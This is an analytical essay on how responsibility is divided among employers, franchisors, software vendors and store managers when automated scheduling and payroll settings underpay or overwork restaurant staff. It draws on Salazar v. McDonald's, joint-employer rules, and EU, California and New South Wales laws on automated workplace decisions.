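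Ana is easier to compensate than Ben. If payroll deducted a break she didn't take, the franchisee owes her half an hour's pay, or $8.50 at her wage of $17 an hour. Workers' compensation insurance, which most American employers must carry, pays for Ben's treatment and part of his lost wages regardless of who was at fault. In return, he generally can't sue his employer. He could try to sue the franchisor or the vendor, but he would have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care and that its software caused the burn.

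Some of the harm has no legal remedy. Few laws set a minimum number of workers for a restaurant counter, so staff usually have no claim against anyone when the software schedules too few people and the evening is exhausting.

Most American employers can dismiss a manager without showing that she was at fault, whereas a regulator needs evidence to fine a franchisee.

### Is the store manager a moral crumple zone?

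*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an accident on somebody who had little control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the automation's design had helped put them in that position.

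Store managers partly fit this description. The manager of the burger restaurant is the person staff and customers can see, but she can't change the labour standard, so it isn't fair to hold her responsible for it. She could have entered the match, though, and it is fair to hold her responsible for not doing so if she had time to make the change and headquarters wouldn't have penalised her for the extra hours.

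There is little direct evidence that chains blame managers for the software's mistakes. The Sears manager's superiors threatened his job because he spent too much on labour, and Brookdale dismissed a manager who had scheduled extra staff without approval. Both faced pressure for departing from a set number, not for following one that proved wrong. That pressure can still lead to managers taking the blame for the software's mistakes, because a manager who is afraid to add staff will be in charge when the shift goes wrong.

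Sometimes the blame falls on somebody below the manager, since a labour standard that is too low makes the counter staff look slow.

People can also use the software to avoid blame. A manager can blame the system for a cut in hours that she made herself, and people at Andon Labs were responsible for the dismissal that headlines attributed to an AI. Investigators can therefore go wrong too if they start by assuming the manager is a scapegoat. They have to establish what she knew and what she could change.

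Companies often respond to concerns about automated decisions by promising to keep a "human in the loop". University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* summarises Elish's objection that the phrase assures people human judgement can always prevail over automation, when shared control makes it harder to determine who is accountable. If a manager must click "approve" before a schedule goes out, the company can attribute every schedule to her, including those she had no time to read.

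Employers can rightly answer part of this by saying that they legally owe the wages, the breaks and any premium pay, whatever tool they used. They can't pass the bill to the manager or excuse themselves by blaming the software. That is the right result for Ana's $8.50, because she doesn't have to find out whose mistake it was.

But the employer's liability determines only who pays Ana. The franchisee can pay her and still discipline the manager for a shortage that came partly from the franchisor's standard. And if the franchisee pays for errors in settings that someone else controls, that party has less reason to correct them.

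### Salazar v. McDonald's

A federal appeals court considered such settings in a case about McDonald's restaurants in Oakland and San Leandro, California. The Haynes family's partnership ran eight of them as a franchisee. Three workers sued Haynes and McDonald's on behalf of about 1,400 people, claiming unpaid overtime and missed breaks.

According to the court's opinion in *Salazar v. McDonald's Corp*, published by Justia, McDonald's required Haynes to use its computer system to open and close each restaurant every day. Haynes also used the scheduling, timekeeping and pay programs that came with the system, which McDonald's encouraged but did not require. Another tool worked out where each employee should stand during a shift and what they should do there.

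Several settings did not match California law:

| Rule | California law | Setting in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Daily overtime | After 8 hours | After 8 hours 59 minutes |
| Weekly overtime | After 40 hours | After 50 hours |
| First meal break | By the end of the fifth hour | After 5¼, 5½ or 6 hours |
| Second meal break | Required on shifts of more than 10 hours | Not required |
| Rest breaks | 10 minutes for roughly every 4 hours | Not scheduled, and no warning if missed |

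If the burger restaurant used these thresholds for pay, someone who worked six eight-hour days would get ordinary wages for all 48 hours. At $16 an hour, she would be $64 short, because the last eight hours should pay time and a half.

The software also assigned every hour of a shift to the day the shift began. Suppose an employee works from 10 pm on Monday to 6 am on Tuesday, then from 4 pm to 10 pm on Tuesday. The software records eight hours on Monday and six on Tuesday, so it calculates no overtime. If the restaurant's workday runs from midnight to midnight, the employee worked 12 hours on Tuesday and is owed overtime for four of them.

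According to the evidence, McDonald's told Haynes that the settings complied with labour law and strongly encouraged it not to change them. Haynes's managers sometimes couldn't change them even to correct overtime. Haynes settled with the workers, paying money and agreeing to a court order. The remaining question was whether McDonald's was liable too.

In 2019, two of the three judges decided that it was not. California law recognises three ways of being someone's employer, and they held that McDonald's met none of them:

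- **Controlling wages, hours or working conditions.** Haynes hired, scheduled, paid and dismissed the staff. The judges regarded the control McDonald's exercised as a way of protecting the quality of its brand.
- **Allowing the work to happen ("suffer or permit").** McDonald's had no power to hire the workers or to stop them from working.
- **Employment under common law.** A franchisor must have a general right of control over matters such as hiring, discipline and daily behaviour at work, and McDonald's did not.

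The workers argued that McDonald's met the second definition because it had caused the violations or could have prevented them. The majority replied that the definition concerns who employs someone, and that a company doesn't become an employer by "giving the employer bad tools or bad advice". They imagined that an IT specialist had designed the system and that Haynes's accountant and lawyer had urged Haynes to use it. The workers' theory would make all three employers of the restaurant staff, which the majority called absurd.

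Chief Judge Thomas dissented on this definition. He traced it to early child labour laws, which held business owners liable if they knew children were working on their premises and failed to prevent it, even if someone else had hired the children. California's Supreme Court had applied the same reasoning to an owner who knows people in the business are earning less than the minimum wage. McDonald's had sent Haynes notices headed "Labor Violations" about shifts with missing breaks, so Thomas thought a trial should decide whether the company knew of the violations and could have stopped them.

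The majority were right that bad advice doesn't make an accountant an employer. But Haynes could ignore its accountant, while it couldn't change some of the software's settings. The majority's comparison leaves out this difference, which mattered in the restaurants. Thomas's reading would cover that situation, but it might also make franchisors liable for violations they merely detected, and they could stop checking as a result.

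Because the case ended before a trial, the judges had to view the evidence in the workers' favour, and nobody proved how much pay the settings cost them. The majority left open whether McDonald's might be liable to Haynes. If it were, the workers could collect from Haynes, their employer, and Haynes could recover the money from McDonald's, which had vouched for the settings.

### What the vendor owes

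Vendors usually have an even more distant relationship with the worker than franchisors do. In *Goonewardene v. ADP*, also from 2019, California's Supreme Court held that a payroll company owed its client's employee no duty of care under the wage laws. The court reasoned that she could already recover her full wages from her employer. In an earlier case cited in *Salazar*, a payroll firm was not an employer even though it calculated workers' pay and issued the cheques from its own account.

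These rulings do little for workers whose employer has closed or can't pay. They also leave the vendor's responsibility to its contract with the chain. That contract may limit what the vendor owes or make the chain responsible for legal compliance, but large chains can negotiate their own terms, so a vendor's published terms don't determine what it would have to pay.

Vendors may be easier to hold liable under discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. The ruling concerned hiring and did not decide whether the software discriminated. A worker who believed a scheduling program gave older staff fewer hours might try the same argument against its vendor.

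### Where the American joint-employer rules stand

When two companies count as joint employers, both can owe duties to the same worker. The United States has no single test for joint employment. The National Labor Relations Board applies one to union rights, the Department of Labor has proposed another for federal wage law, and states such as California have their own.

The NLRB has repeatedly changed its test for joint employment. Baisden (2026), in *NLRB And DOL Publish Significant Rules Governing Joint Employment*, explains that under a 2015 decision, *Browning-Ferris*, a company could be a joint employer if it had the potential to control another company's workers. A 2020 rule required substantial, direct and immediate control that the company actually used. The board tried to widen the test again in 2023, but a federal court in Texas blocked that rule. According to Mondaq's *Labor Policy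 Pendulum Swings Again*, a final rule in February 2026 largely restored the 2020 version.

Hours of work are on the board's list of essential conditions. A franchisor whose program writes schedules that the franchisee can't edit would therefore be closer to joint employment than one that only supplies a forecast. Having the right to control hours isn't enough if the franchisor never uses it.

In April 2026, the Department of Labor proposed a rule for deciding when a company is a joint employer for wage purposes. National Law Review's *A New DOL Joint Employment Rule?* (2026) lists four main factors: whether the company hires or fires the worker, controls the schedule or working conditions to a substantial degree, sets the pay, and keeps the employment records. A right to control the worker would carry some weight even if the company never used it, but quality standards and being a franchisor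 would not count for or against joint employment. Each joint employer would be liable for the full amount of any unpaid wages.

It is unclear how the proposal would treat a franchisor's software. If the franchisor's servers hold every clock-in, the franchisor may be keeping the employment records or only storing them for the franchisee. The department had apparently not issued a final version by late November 2026. National Law Review's *US Department of Labor Proposes New Rule on Joint Employer Status* describes the proposal as the department's first attempt at a framework since July 2021. Until it is final, courts in different places apply different tests. Even a final version wouldn't change the California definitions that decided *Salazar*.

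### Which laws reach a shift schedule

Several newer laws regulate automated decisions directly, regardless of who employs the worker. Their titles suggest broad coverage. An ordinary case to test this is a store where a program drafts next week's schedule from the forecast, wages and staff availability, and the manager approves it.

| Law | Does it reach this schedule? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
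| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Only if the manager's approval is a formality and the effect on a worker is serious | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, employment category | Probably not, unless the program uses workers' behaviour or traits | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No, because a restaurant chain isn't a labour platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
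| California's privacy regulations | Only if the program replaces, or nearly replaces, the manager's decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Mostly no; its main duties concern discipline and dismissal | From 1 July 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No; it covers hiring and promotion | City enforcement since July 2023 |
| New South Wales' digital work systems law | Yes, if the schedule puts workers' health or safety at risk | Main duties not yet in force in April 2026 |

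#### Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Decisions necessary for a contract are one exception, but the employer must then let the worker reach a human and contest the result. European regulators have said that the article still applies if human involvement is only a token gesture. It may therefore cover a schedule that goes out automatically and that the manager never looks at, even if she has the right to edit it.

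The effect also has to be serious. Moving one shift by an hour probably isn't serious enough, but cutting someone from 28 hours a week to 20 may be. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders couldn't properly contest algorithmic decisions that shut some of them out of work. That case involved a platform, but the article applies to restaurants too. Even where the article doesn't apply, workers can use the GDPR's separate right of access to request their own data, such as clock-in times.

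The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A program that divides hours by each person's sales, as in the example of Ana and Ben, would probably count as high-risk. One that uses only availability and wages probably would not, though lawyers could argue that hours are among the "terms of work-related relationships", which are also on the list. An optimiser that only follows rules people wrote may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

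Where the Act does apply, the employer must tell workers before using the system, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Lawmakers postponed these duties to December 2027.

The Platform Work Directive goes further on some points, requiring platforms to explain certain decisions in writing and answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. These rights may apply to a courier who delivers a restaurant's burgers but not to the cook who made them.

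#### California and New York

In the United States, California's privacy regulations come closest to covering ordinary schedules. The law firm Akin notes that their list of significant employment decisions includes the allocation or assignment of work. Covered employers must give notice before using software for these decisions and let workers opt out, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Littler, also a law firm, adds that these employers have had to assess privacy risks since January 2026.

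The main limit of the regulations is that they cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change it. A manager with eight seconds for each shift would struggle to meet that standard. The regulations therefore give chains a reason to allow managers more time, but also to claim in writing that they already do.

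Opting out may not always be possible. According to slides on a draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency, the draft made an exception for work-allocation tools that the business had evaluated.

The regulations also exclude small employers. According to Littler, they generally apply to businesses with more than $26.6 million in annual revenue or large volumes of personal data. A franchisee with eight restaurants that each take in $3 million a year has revenue of $24 million, so its staff could have no rights under the regulations even if people doing the same work at a nearby company-owned restaurant have them.

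On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a term the law doesn't define, a human must corroborate the result and the worker must receive written notice. Workers can also ask for a description of the data the system used.

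A broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the version he signed, a restaurant that dismisses a worker over an attendance score must have a person check the score. If the restaurant instead cuts the worker to four hours a week until they resign, it may not have to check the score unless the worker can show that the cut was discipline.

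One clause does apply to scheduling. National Law Review's *California Passes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that employers may not use automated systems to violate labour or workplace safety laws. Such violations were already illegal, but the clause could make it easier for the state to act against settings like those in *Salazar*, if the program meets the law's definition. The clause still binds only the employer, not the company that chose the settings.

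New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of tools that employers use to screen people for hiring or promotion. The law would cover software that ranked the restaurant's job applicants but not software that scheduled them once hired.

#### New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia, brought digital scheduling under its workplace safety law. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", so even a simple optimiser counts. According to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk.

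This law applies whether or not a manager approved the schedule. A business would have to consider whether three people can safely run the counter and fryers during a match. LSJ, the journal of the state's Law Society, lists excessive workloads, performance metrics and surveillance among the risks to control. The law firm Holding Redlich says the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. A franchisee would still have this duty if the franchisor's program made the schedule.

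Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible, said that if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact" (quoted by Mondaq). Taken literally, this would put store managers in Elish's crumple zone, but the new duties fall on the business.

The law has not yet been tested. It received assent on 18 February 2026, but SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, says the main duties will begin by proclamation after it publishes guidelines on inspections by entry permit holders, who are usually union officials. A safety law also won't help with every bad schedule. For example, a schedule that cuts a worker's week by eight hours may leave them unable to pay the rent without making their work unsafe.

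### A name for every setting

Naming a person responsible for each labour standard and pay rule would help divide responsibility as well as get errors corrected. On the short-staffed Friday, the store manager would answer for the missing match, and a named person at the franchisor would answer for the 1.6 minutes.

The person named to answer for the decision could become a new scapegoat. Someone who is responsible for the labour standard but needs the finance department's permission to raise it has little more control than the store manager, so the person named should be whoever can approve the cost.

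Franchisors have a legal reason not to name someone at headquarters who controls a restaurant's schedules, because doing so could become evidence of joint employment. National Law Review's article on the Labor Department's proposal advises franchisors to check their contracts for broad rights to direct or discipline franchisees' workers. Giving up control in response makes the franchisee more independent, but if a franchisor keeps control of the software's settings and just avoids recording who is in charge of them, errors become harder to fix.

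Lawmakers could remove this conflict by making companies' responsibility for a setting independent of whether they employ the workers it affects. The employer would still pay the worker first, but could then recover the cost from any company that had locked the faulty setting or assured it that the setting was lawful. This would meet the *Salazar* majority's objection, since an IT specialist could owe money to a client without becoming the employer of its staff. Vendors and franchisors would probably charge more to cover the risk, but they can correct a setting once for all their clients, who would otherwise each have to discover the error separately.

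### Logs and answers

Recovering the cost requires proof of who set what. A useful log would contain the forecast, the labour standard, the budget, the software's draft and every later change, with names and times. Workers could see the entries that affect them and totals for the site, while inspectors could see everything. Neither would need the vendor's code, so trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse access. Colleagues' privacy is a better reason, so a worker shouldn't receive everyone's availability and absences.

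Companies would also have to keep the logs long enough. Under federal wage law, American workers generally have two years to claim unpaid wages. If a wrong setting costs a worker $4 a week for two years, she loses $416, but logs kept for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, would cover just $104 of that loss. New York's three-year rule for scheduling records is a better model.

A log is of little use to a worker if nobody has to respond to what she finds in it. A rule could require employers to answer objections within two weeks, as the Platform Work Directive requires of platforms, and either correct the setting or explain why they are keeping it. If each worker in a chain of 10,000 objected twice a year and each answer took 15 minutes, the chain would need 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees. By comparison, the single wrong pay setting in the earlier example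 cost workers in a chain of that size about $2.1 million a year.

Most of that benefit would go to the workers, so a chain that considers only its own costs may not create such a system voluntarily. A chain that did create one could answer every objection with the same form letter. Requiring each reply to state the setting's current value and the evidence for it would make this harder, because counter staff could dispute a specific answer such as "1.6 minutes, last timed in 2019."

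Two weeks is too long a wait for a worker who has a bad shift tomorrow, so the store manager still needs the power to change the schedule herself.
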